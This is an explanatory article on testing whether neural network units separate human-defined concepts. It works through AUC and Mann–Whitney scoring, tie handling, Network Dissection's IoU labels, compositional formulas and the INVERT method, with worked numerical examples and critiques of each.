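# Testing whether neural network units separate human-defined concepts

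## Units, concepts and the AUC score

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through many simple arithmetic steps in successive layers. Its designers choose the layout, but a training procedure sets the numerical weights, often millions of them, and nobody specifies what any part is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One common approach is to record how strongly a single component responds to many inputs, then look for a description people would understand, such as "dog" or "Chinese text", that fits the responses. Some description will nearly always fit a little, so researchers need a score for how well it fits and an estimate of how high that score could get by chance.

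### Units and concepts

A *unit* is any part of a network that yields one number per input, called its *activation*. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the labelling method INVERT, formally defines a unit as a function from inputs to real numbers. This covers single neurons and any combination of neurons that produces a single number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a similar definition. It includes directions in a layer, which are weighted sums of the layer's neurons. One example is a concept activation vector, which comes from training a simple classifier, or probe, on the layer. The definition also includes the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activations into parts meant to be easier to interpret. It excludes larger components such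 as attention heads.

Many units in image models produce a grid of values rather than one number. For example, a channel in a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which might give a seven-by-seven grid. *Pooling* reduces the grid to one number, usually the average or the maximum. Suppose a channel has the value 4.9 in one cell for one photograph and zero in the other 48, while for another photograph it has 0.2 in every cell. Average pooling ranks the second photograph higher (0.2 against 0.1), but max pooling ranks the first far higher (4.9 against 0.2). Average pooling can therefore understate a unit's strong response to small objects. Bykov and colleagues use average pooling by default, but they switched to max pooling for networks that classify individual pixels.

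A *concept* is a yes-or-no label that is 1 if the input has a given property and 0 if it does not. In practice, people supply the labels. Most of the INVERT experiments use the validation set of ImageNet, which has 50,000 photographs, 50 in each of 1,000 classes. Bykov and colleagues added 473 broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so that a photograph of a garbage truck also counts as "truck" and "motor vehicle". The share of inputs that carry a concept is its *concept fraction*. For a single ImageNet class it is 50 in 50,000, or 0.1%, and concepts this rare cause problems for several of the scores that people use. The yes-or-no labels are also crude, since a truck that fills the frame and one half hidden behind a tree get the same label.

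The *probing dataset* is the set of labelled inputs used to compare activations with concepts. It is often the network's own training or validation data, though some researchers build a special one. Results depend on what the dataset contains and how it is labelled. If it has dogs and cars but no cats, nobody can use it to discover that a supposed dog unit also responds to cats. Searching the labels also can't identify a property that nobody labelled. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend choosing a unit's description on one set of inputs and evaluating it on another, a step that is easy to skip in practice.

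"This unit responds to trucks" is a *global* explanation because it describes the unit's behaviour across a whole population of inputs. A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the network classified a particular photograph as a truck, and is often a heat map over the picture. A heat map for one photograph is poor evidence of what a unit responds to in general, and a global label does not show whether the unit mattered for that photograph.

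### Counting pairs

The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen input without it. If every input with the concept is paired with every input without it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the input with the concept has the higher activation.

For example, a unit might have activations 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on three inputs with the concept, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four inputs without it. Pairing each input with the concept with each input without it gives twelve pairs. In the table, 1 marks a pair in which the input with the concept has the higher activation.

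| With the concept | against 0.7 | against 0.3 | against 0.2 | against 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Ten of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. An AUC near 0 is also informative, because it means the unit's activation is reliably low when the concept is present.

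AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the receiver operating characteristic. Every activation above a chosen threshold counts as a "yes". The curve plots the share of concept inputs that pass against the share of other inputs that wrongly pass, as the threshold is lowered step by step. In the example, the curve rises to one third (the 0.9), moves right by a quarter (the 0.7), rises to the top (the 0.6 and 0.4) and moves right for the remaining three quarters. The area is ¼ × ⅓ + ¾ × 1, which is 0.83 again.

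Interpreting this area as a count over pairs became familiar in medicine. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) analyzed 109 brain scans that one reader had rated from 1, "definitely normal", to 5, "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans gave 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan, and the area was 0.893. The same calculation applies to a neural network unit, with the unit's activation in place of the reader's rating and a concept in place of the disease.

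The AUC depends only on the order of the activations. If the 0.9 in the example were 900, the AUC would still be 0.83. This makes it easier to compare units, whose scales can differ greatly, and avoids assuming that the activations follow a bell curve or any other distribution. However, the AUC doesn't measure how far apart the activations are, so a unit at 0.51 on every truck and 0.50 on everything else gets a perfect score.

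### From the count to a p-value

The count of ten is called the *Mann–Whitney U statistic*. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, built a significance test on it, equivalent to one Frank Wilcoxon had proposed two years earlier. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC, so computing an AUC already involves most of the calculation needed for the test.

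The test's *null hypothesis*, the statement that the data may give grounds to reject, is that the unit's activations have the same distribution whether or not the concept is present. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

With seven inputs, one can find the exact p-value by listing the possible outcomes. The activations are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Under the null hypothesis, the three inputs with the concept are equally likely to hold any of the 35 possible sets of three ranks. Ranks 7, 6 and 5 give U = 12, which is perfect separation. Ranks 7, 6 and 4 give 11. Ranks 7, 6 and 3 give 10, as do ranks 7, 5 and 4, which are the ranks in the example. So 4 of the 35 sets give a U of at least 10, the observed value, and the exact one-sided p-value is 4/35, about 0.11. A one-sided test counts only unusually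 high activations on the concept as extreme. A two-sided test also counts the four equally extreme results in the other direction and gives 8/35, about 0.23.

On a dataset this small, a unit with no relation to the concept would reach an AUC of 0.83 about once in nine tries and perfect separation once in 35.

The same AUC is much stronger evidence when there is more data. With 30 inputs that contain the concept and 40 that don't, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a U of 1,000 out of a possible 1,200. For larger samples, U closely follows a bell curve under the null hypothesis. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* gives its mean as nm/2 and its variance as nm(n + m + 1)/12, where n and m are the sizes of the two groups. Here the mean is 600 and the standard deviation is about 84, so the observed U is 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the one-sided p-value is roughly one in a million.

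A p-value thus depends on both the strength of the separation and the amount of data. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), writing for the American Statistical Association in *The ASA Statement on p values*, warn that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. They also reject the most common misreading, that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. For example, a p-value of 0.11 does not mean there is an 11% chance that the unit has nothing to do with the concept.

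*Multiple testing* is a separate problem. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a true null hypothesis has a one in twenty chance of rejection, so if every null hypothesis is true, about five of 100 tests will still come out "significant". The probability of at least one such false rejection is the *family-wise error rate*, and for 100 independent tests it is 99.4%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 100 would have to reach 0.0005. Labelling a unit raises this problem because it usually means scoring hundreds of concepts and keeping the best one. Reporting only the best concept's p-value does not solve it. Wasserstein and Lazar hold that readers need to know how many analyses someone ran and how they chose which ones to report.

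### Ties

The seven activations in the example are all different, but real datasets often contain ties. Many networks set negative values to zero, so a unit can be exactly zero on much of the dataset, and sparse autoencoder features are trained to be inactive most of the time. Mann and Whitney assumed continuous distributions, for which exact ties have probability zero. Hanley and McNeil could not assume this because ties are common among ratings on a five-point scale, so they gave each tied pair half a point. MathWorld's *Mann-Whitney U Test* describes half credit as the common convention, and Oikarinen and colleagues follow it when they compute this score.

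The formula that Bykov and colleagues print for INVERT counts a pair only if the activation with the concept is strictly higher, so ties get no credit. The effect is negligible when there are few ties, but it can be large for a unit whose activations are mostly zero. For example, a unit might have activations of 0.9, 0 and 0 with the concept and 0.7, 0, 0 and 0 without it. The 0.9 is higher in all four of its pairs. Each zero with the concept is lower than the 0.7 and ties with the other three activations, which makes six ties. Under the half-credit rule the AUC is 7/12, or 0.58, slightly better than chance. Under the printed formula it is 4/12, or 0.33, which would suggest that the unit responds to the absence of the concept.

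The strict formula does not support that reading either. The same unit scores 2/12, or 0.17, for "not the concept". If ties get half credit, the scores for a concept and its opposite always add up to 1, so 0.5 is a sensible midpoint. Without half credit, a unit that is zero on every input scores 0 for every concept, when it should score 0.5. Average pooling makes exact ties rarer, because after the step that removes negative values, a channel's average is zero only if its whole grid is zero. Still, the AUC of a unit that is often zero is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were scored.

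### Separating, representing and using a concept

The claims that a unit *separates* a concept, that it *represents* the concept, and that the network *uses* it sound alike but need different evidence.

The AUC measures separation, which is a relation between a unit's activations and the concept labels on one probing dataset. Separation is the only one of these claims that a small Mann–Whitney p-value directly supports.

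A unit represents a concept if its activation tracks that concept, rather than something broader or something that merely occurs alongside it. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" unit is active on the first three and inactive on the rest. To score the unit for "dog", each of the two dogs is paired with each of the four other animals. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order and two are ties with the cat, so with half credit for ties the AUC is 7/8, or 0.88. The unit does separate dogs from the other animals in this dataset, but "dog" is the wrong name for it. The concept "pet" scores a perfect 1, but someone without a label for "pet" could not discover this.

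A unit can also separate a concept by responding to a feature that is correlated with it. If nearly all the cows in a dataset stand on grass and few other animals do, a unit that responds to grass will separate cows very well. More photographs of the same kind would only lower the p-value. Photographs of cows on beaches and of grass without cows would help show whether the unit responds to cows or to grass.

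A unit's AUC does not show whether the network uses the unit. The AUC is calculated from the unit's activation, which depends only on the input and the layers before the unit. The layers after it compute the output from that activation and many others. If every weight leading out of the unit were zero, its AUC would stay the same, but the network's answers would not depend on the unit. Evidence of use has to come from those outgoing weights, or from an intervention such as setting the unit to zero and checking whether the answers change. A network may also depend heavily on a unit that scores poorly for every concept in the dataset, because nobody labelled what the unit responds to.

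## Network Dissection: comparing units with segmentation masks

The AUC uses one number per image, so it doesn't measure where in the image a unit responds. A convolutional channel's grid of activations, its *activation map*, shows roughly where in a photograph the channel responds, and a *segmentation mask* marks the pixels that belong to a concept. An older method, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), uses both to name each channel after the concept whose masks best match the places where the channel is most active.

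### From activation map to label

The procedure needs no training. Bau and colleagues run every image in the probing dataset through the network, record the activation maps, and then do the following for each unit:

1. They find the value that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. This is the unit's threshold. Since it comes from the unit's own activations, units with very different scales all end up active on about the same share of positions.
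2. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest values. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask.
3. They compare the unit's masks with each concept's masks over the whole dataset, using intersection over union (IoU).
4. They name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

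If U(x) is the unit's mask for image x and C(x) is the concept's mask, the score is

IoU = Σ |U(x) ∩ C(x)| / Σ |U(x) ∪ C(x)|

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over images. In the small photograph below, B marks pixels in both masks, U pixels where only the unit is active, and D pixels that belong to a dog but where the unit is inactive.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
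| Row 1 | · | U | B | B | · | · |
| Row 2 | · | U | B | B | · | · |
| Row 3 | · | · | D | D | · | · |
| Row 4 | · | · | D | D | · | · |

Four pixels are in both masks and ten are in at least one, so the IoU is 0.4. Suppose a second photograph of the same size has a dog that fills 20 pixels, and the unit is inactive throughout. The totals across both photographs are 4 and 30, so the IoU falls to 0.13. Averaging the two photographs' separate scores would have given 0.2, but adding up pixels first gives large objects more weight.

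The fixed threshold also limits how high the IoU can be. A unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/5, or 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, the IoU can't reach 0.04. A low IoU may mean that the unit responds in the wrong places, or only that it responds to a small part of a concept that covers many pixels.

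### Broden and the first results

Bau and colleagues built their probing dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), by merging five existing collections. It has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Coverage is uneven, with an average of 59,250 images per colour but only 38 per scene.

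To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to judge units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, they agreed with earlier human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. For those 194, raters accepted the Network Dissection label 71% of the time, while a second group accepted the human-written one 91% of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The 71% covers only units that people could already describe, so the rate for all units is probably lower. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, reports that 55 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer responded to colours or textures, while 114 of the 194 in the last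 convolutional layer responded to objects.

Another experiment tested whether individual units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the same layer do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces them with 256 weighted mixtures of the originals. The rotation loses no information because it can be undone, but the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. So the match with human concepts depends partly on the individual units, and not just on the layer as a whole.

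Bau and colleagues also used this count of distinct concepts to compare networks. ResNet came out ahead of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and training on scenes produced more matches than training on objects. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour units, which is a useful sanity check because it never received colour as input. The ranking of architectures is less clear-cut, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first.

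Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, updated the method by using masks from a segmentation model instead of human annotators, raising the active share to 1%, and searching 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched "airplane", although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar". Its IoU was 0.09, but a threshold on its highest activation in each image distinguished airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%, so a unit with a low IoU can still detect fairly well whether an image contains a concept.

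They also tested whether the network used its units. When they set four units to zero, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. According to their labels, the four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Zeroing the 20 most important units for this class reduced this accuracy to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes barely changed. This is good evidence that the network relies on a few units for each class. It is weaker evidence that a high IoU score indicates a unit the network relies on, because the researchers chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by IoU. However, units important to many classes tended to have higher IoU scores.

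Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that nobody explained the cut-off of 0.04, that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3, and that as many as 37 units in one ResNet share the label "airplane". Bau and colleagues had said that other cut-offs leave the ranking of networks unchanged. That is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between networks, but it doesn't establish whether to believe the label of a unit that scores 0.05.

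Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in each of three networks. On average, buses in ImageNet photographs activated these units more than other things did. But none of the three units met an earlier standard for object detectors, which requires at least three quarters of the 60 most activating images to show the object. That standard is hard to meet here because only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are buses. Still, "bus" is a poor description of a unit if most of its strongest responses are to something else.

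### Adding AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection assigns each unit a single concept, even if the unit responds to several. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the search to logical formulas that combine concepts. The mask for a formula is easy to compute from the concept masks. OR keeps the pixels in either mask, AND keeps those in both, and NOT keeps those outside a mask. For instance, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" marks the water or river pixels that aren't blue.

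There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used *beam search*. They kept the ten best single concepts, combined each with every other concept, kept the ten best results, and repeated this until the formulas reached a maximum length. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, the mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, because longer formulas have more ways to fit the same images. Individual examples are more persuasive. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length ten raised the IoU to 0.17 by adding baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds while excluding football fields.

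Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. Telling the two apart takes human judgment. The images for one unit all contain vertical rails, but the dataset has no label for these, so the unit's formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", looks like a random list.

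Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The concepts were mostly the presence of particular words, and each sentence pair counted as one input, so no masks were needed. Many units followed crude rules. One unit, active when the second sentence contained "nobody", pushed the model towards "contradiction". When Mu and Andreas added "Nobody but" to the start of "the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly predicted "contradiction". The model tended to be less accurate on inputs that activated units with higher IoU (a correlation of −0.60), so a unit that is easy to describe may have learned a bad shortcut. In the image model, the correlation between IoU and accuracy was positive (0.31).

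Beam search can miss the best formula because it never revisits earlier choices. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula up to a given length. On Broden, with formulas of up to three concepts, beam search returned a different formula for 9% of the units they examined in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Where the ResNet formulas differed, the optimal search raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077. But formulas with similar scores can differ in meaning. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", while the optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which doesn't require the sink to be white.

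### What masks add and what they cost

Segmentation masks help separate a concept from its surroundings. In the earlier example of cows on grass, the active pixels of a grass unit would lie mostly around the cow, so "grass" would score higher than "cow". Masks don't help when the misleading feature lies on the object itself, as a saddle does on a horse. Activation maps are also coarse. If a seven-by-seven map is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a 32-by-32 square, so the unit's mask can't follow the outline of a small object.

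Network Dissection requires somebody to outline every concept in every image. Segmentation models now reduce this work. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used a model that can outline whatever a user names in words. For the strongest activations of 512 ResNet-18 units, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. However, the segmentation model's mistakes can end up in the labels.

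Comparing masks also takes a lot of computation. In La Rosa and Gilpin's tests on Broden, plain beam search took 5,929 seconds per unit, or about 35 days for a layer of 512 units processed one after another. Better-guided beam searches cut this to about two minutes per unit. The location evidence is available only for units with a spatial map, which excludes those in fully connected layers.

The usual threshold also discards all but the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, so the label may not describe the rest. They proposed dividing the activations into several ranges and explaining each one separately. However, IoU scores from different ranges are hard to compare, because large masks overlap more than small ones by chance.

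The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is eight times the overlap expected by chance, which is roughly 0.005. If a unit's active pixels, which make up 0.5% of the dataset, had no relation to a concept that covers 5% of it, the two masks would share 0.5% × 5%, or 0.025%, of all pixels. Together they would cover about 5.5%, which gives an IoU of roughly 0.005. The chance IoU would be no higher than 0.005 for a concept of any other size.

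But the calculation wrongly treats pixels as independent. Active regions and objects both cover patches of neighboring pixels, and some Broden concepts have as few as ten images, so chance overlap in one or two photographs could produce a respectable score. Choosing the best of more than a thousand candidate labels, or vastly more when formulas are allowed, also raises the score expected by chance. Many scores are low enough for this to matter. Bykov and colleagues found a mean IoU of 0.012 for the best single concepts in the third layer of a ResNet-18. One could estimate the chance level by pairing each activation map with the masks of a different photograph and repeating the whole search many times. Neither Network Dissection nor Compositional Explanations includes such a test for individual labels.

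## INVERT: labelling units from image labels alone

INVERT, short for Inverse Recognition, needs no masks, only a list of the concepts in each image, and it scores concepts by AUC instead of IoU. The name refers to reversing ordinary classifier training, which adjusts the network until a unit detects a chosen concept. Bykov and colleagues start with a fixed unit and look for the concept it detects best. They reduce the unit's output to one number per image, compute its AUC for every concept, then search for the combination of concepts with the highest AUC.

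### Classes and broader categories

The 1,473 concepts are the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories from WordNet, which arranges nouns in a hierarchy from specific to general. An entry's *hypernyms* are the more general terms above it. Every ImageNet class is also a WordNet entry, so Bykov and colleagues could add the broader categories without re-examining the photographs.

A single class has a concept fraction of 0.1%, so a category that covers seven classes has a concept fraction of 0.7%. Without such categories, a unit that responds to all trucks could at best be described by one kind of truck or a long list of them. However, WordNet groups things by meaning, and a unit may respond to things that share a shape or colour instead. A unit that responds to anything striped would score poorly for every category.

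### The search

The formulas use AND, OR and NOT, and the search is a version of the beam search that Mu and Andreas used for masks. The user sets the formula length L, the beam size B, and a minimum α and maximum β for the concept fraction. With k concepts, the search runs as follows:

1. List the k concepts and their k negations, and compute the AUC of all 2k. Keep the B best whose concept fraction lies between α and β.
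2. Join each of these B formulas to each of the 2k concepts and negations, once with AND and once with OR. This produces B × 2k × 2, or 4Bk, new formulas.
3. Compute the AUC of each new formula, and again keep the B best that lie within the bounds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas contain L concepts, then return the one with the highest AUC.

With 1,473 concepts and a beam size of 3, the first step tests 2,946 candidates and each later step tests 17,676. A search for formulas of length three therefore tests 38,298 candidates. A formula of that length can be built in about 100 billion ways, although many are equivalent.

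Bykov and colleagues normally set the maximum fraction to 0.5, which rules out most uses of NOT. "NOT garbage truck" is true of 99.9% of the photographs, so it is rejected at the first step, and "pickup OR NOT garbage truck" fails for the same reason. NOT therefore appears almost entirely in AND NOT. Plain AND is also of little use on ImageNet, because each photograph has only one class. "Garbage truck AND pickup" describes no photographs, and "garbage truck AND truck" is equivalent to "garbage truck". Useful formulas mostly add a group of photographs with OR or remove one with AND NOT.

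The bounds apply at every step, including the first, which restricts the formulas the search can reach. If the minimum is 0.5%, a single class is too small to start a formula, so the search has to start from a category of at least five classes before it can add or remove single classes. It can't build a list of five unrelated classes one at a time, even though the finished list would meet the minimum.

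Beam search can also miss the best formula, as La Rosa and Gilpin found for masks where concepts overlap. ImageNet classes don't overlap with one another, but WordNet categories overlap with the classes below them. INVERT also tends to use a narrower beam than Mu and Andreas, who used a width of ten. It uses three in its main analysis and one in a worked illustration. La Rosa and Gilpin measured the loss in IoU from missing the best formula, so their figures don't apply to AUC.

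### Neuron 88: precision against breadth

Neuron 88 is a unit in the average-pooling layer of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Bykov and colleagues labelled it three times with formulas of length three, raising the minimum concept fraction to 0.5% for the second label and 1% for the third.

| Formula | Concept fraction | Photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 150 | 0.960 |
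| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 350 | 0.923 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 800 | 0.823 |

Bykov and colleagues call this the *simplicity–precision tradeoff*. They found it in 50 randomly chosen units from each of four networks (ResNet18, GoogleNet, EfficientNet B0 and the vision transformer ViT B/16). With no minimum, a single class usually had the highest AUC. For a given minimum, longer formulas recovered some of the lost AUC, but broader labels still tended to score lower.

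Arithmetic explains much of this. If two concepts share no photographs, the AUC of "A OR B" is almost exactly the average of their AUCs, weighted by the number of photographs in each. Joining a class with an AUC of 0.97 to an equally large one at 0.93 gives about 0.95. The result differs slightly from the average because photographs in A no longer count as negatives for B, and vice versa, but for classes of 50 photographs among 50,000 the difference is about 0.001 at most. So adding a second class to a unit's best class nearly always lowers the score, even when the unit responds strongly to both.

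In the table, the second formula for Neuron 88 contains all three classes in the first, plus four more kinds of truck. By the same arithmetic, those four must have an average AUC of about 0.89 for the overall AUC to fall only from 0.960 to 0.923. The unit therefore responds strongly to them too. On average, a photograph of one of these trucks activates it more strongly than about 89% of photographs outside the formula. The first label has the highest AUC and is the most precise, but it is too narrow, and someone who saw only that label would wrongly conclude that the unit responds only to three kinds of vehicle.

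The third formula is harder to defend, since an AUC of 0.82 means that many of the buses, motorcycles and other things it covers hardly stand out. But there is no rule for where to stop. Bykov and colleagues use a minimum of zero in some experiments, 0.2% in another and 0.35% in an illustration, and changing the minimum can change a unit's name.

The minimum matters even more if images carry several labels. In another comparison, Bykov and colleagues labelled units in a ResNet18 scene classifier with concepts from ADE20k, the part of Broden in which annotators had outlined many objects per photograph. For units in the fourth layer, the mean AUC was 0.896 with single concepts and 0.997 with formulas of length two. On ImageNet, a second concept brings no such jump. The jump on ADE20k probably comes from formulas that join two concepts with AND. If photographs have many labels, some pairs of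 labels will occur together in only one or two photographs. If those are among the photographs that activate the unit most, the AUC is close to 1, which is not impressive for a concept that covers so few photographs. With thousands of pairs to choose from, the search will often find such a pair. The mean IoU of the labels also fell from 0.006 to 0.002, which fits this explanation.

The labels in this comparison also show the effect of pooling. With single concepts, Network Dissection's labels for the fourth-layer units had a mean IoU of 0.058 and a mean AUC of 0.837, so INVERT's had a higher AUC and a much lower IoU. Network Dissection labelled one third-layer unit "car", while INVERT labelled it "ocean". Photographs of the ocean were among those that activated the unit most on average, yet "ocean" had an IoU of zero. This can happen if a unit responds moderately across a whole picture of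 the sea, so that the average is high but no position reaches the top 0.5% that Network Dissection counts. Bykov and colleagues treat such cases as evidence against IoU, but the unit could equally be responding strongly to small parts of cars and weakly to wide expanses of water.

### A test with known answers

A classifier's output units have known labels, unlike its hidden units. Training makes the "goldfish" output respond to goldfish, so a labelling method should return "goldfish" for it. Bykov and colleagues ran INVERT and Network Dissection on the output units of five networks and counted how often each method returned the correct class.

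| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | outline objects | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN | outline objects | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet18 | classify images | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogleNet | classify images | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 | classify images | 19.1% | 86.9% |

Network Dissection does much worse in the bottom three rows, but the set-up put it at a disadvantage. It needs masks, and ImageNet has none, so Bykov and colleagues made them from *bounding boxes*, the rectangles that annotators draw around objects. A box around a giraffe is largely sky and grass. The larger problem is that a classifier's output unit produces one number for the whole photograph rather than a map, so there is no location to compare with a mask.

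Suppose this one number is copied to every pixel of the image. The test used 20,000 photographs, so a unit's top 0.5% would consist of 100 whole photographs. If the classes are equally common, there are 20 photographs of each. Suppose also that the output unit for tabby cats works perfectly, so the 20 tabbies activate it most, and that 20 tiger cats come next. All 40 are then among the 100 active photographs. If the boxes around the tabbies fill half the picture on average, the IoU for "tabby" is 20 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.10. If the boxes around the tiger cats fill 60%, the IoU for "tiger cat" is 0.12, and Network Dissection returns the wrong label. Among similar classes, the label would depend on which animal fills more of the frame. INVERT returns the right label, because the AUC is 1 for "tabby" and 0.999 for "tiger cat".

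The margin is very thin, however. If one of the 20 tabby photographs is odd and lands in the middle of the ranking, the AUC for "tabby" drops to about 0.975, and "tiger cat" wins. One misplaced photograph has this much effect because there are only 20, whereas ranking just below the right class barely lowers a label's AUC. Something like this may account for part of INVERT's 27% error rate on ResNet18.

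*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) includes a test that suits Network Dissection better. It used a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, Broden's human annotations, and the 267 output units whose class name is also a Broden concept. Network Dissection named 43.8% of these units correctly. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 19% from the ImageNet test, because the network and the list of candidate labels both differ, but 19% is probably unusually low for the method. The output units still had no map in this test, and 43.8% is not high either.

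The first two rows of the table are a fairer comparison, because segmentation networks produce a map for each class. The percentages fit 77 and 80 correct units out of 81 for Mask R-CNN, and 20 out of 21 for both methods on FCN. Those totals would be the 80 and 20 object classes plus one background unit. The methods then differ by three units on Mask R-CNN and none on FCN, which is too little to call INVERT more accurate. But INVERT did about as well using image labels alone, while Network Dissection used an outline of every object. For many users, that is a better argument for INVERT than the 50-point gaps.

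In another check, on the output units of a Faster R-CNN object detector, AUC and IoU both clearly separated correct labels from wrong ones. The mean AUC was 0.956 for the correct label and 0.501 for a randomly chosen wrong label. The mean IoU was 0.836 for the correct label and 0.008 for the wrong one.

These are all easy cases. Training pushes an output unit to rank its own class above everything else, which is what the AUC measures, and the correct label is always on the list. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that such tests cover only output units and fixed labels. Hidden units have no assigned class and may respond to something that isn't on the list, so an accuracy of 87% on output units doesn't imply that 87% of the labels for hidden units are right.

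### Running time

INVERT takes much less compute than a search over masks, because it tests a formula by combining one yes-or-no label per photograph, while Compositional Explanations, the method of Mu and Andreas, combines whole masks. Scoring also takes little compute, because the same ranking of photographs by activation works for all 17,676 formulas in a round, and the AUC of each formula follows from the ranks of the photographs that satisfy it. In the example from the first section, the three inputs with the concept had ranks 7, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. Subtracting the lowest possible sum, 1 + 2 + 3, gives the U of 10, and dividing by the 12 pairs gives the AUC.

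Bykov and colleagues timed both methods on the 2,048 units in the fourth layer of an object detector, using one graphics processor and formulas of one to three concepts. Both methods finished in a matter of hours, and INVERT was faster. For each image, they gave Compositional Explanations a seven-by-seven map of 49 numbers and INVERT a single average. Full-resolution masks would presumably have made the difference in time larger. INVERT saves some of this time by discarding information about where a unit is active, so it can't check whether a "cow" unit is active on the cow or on the grass.

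### Labelled data or a second model

INVERT still needs every image in the probing dataset to be labelled for the presence or absence of each concept, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge. ImageNet already had such labels, but labelling a new concept can be expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking one unit's label on every image costs about $600, with three paid raters per image.

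They also measured an error rate of 13% among their raters, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 50 of 50,000 photographs and one rater with that error rate labels them all, the rater would correctly mark about 44 photographs and wrongly mark about 6,500. A unit that detected the concept perfectly would have an AUC of roughly 0.50 against those labels. Using several raters per image and combining their answers well would reduce these errors, but both take effort.

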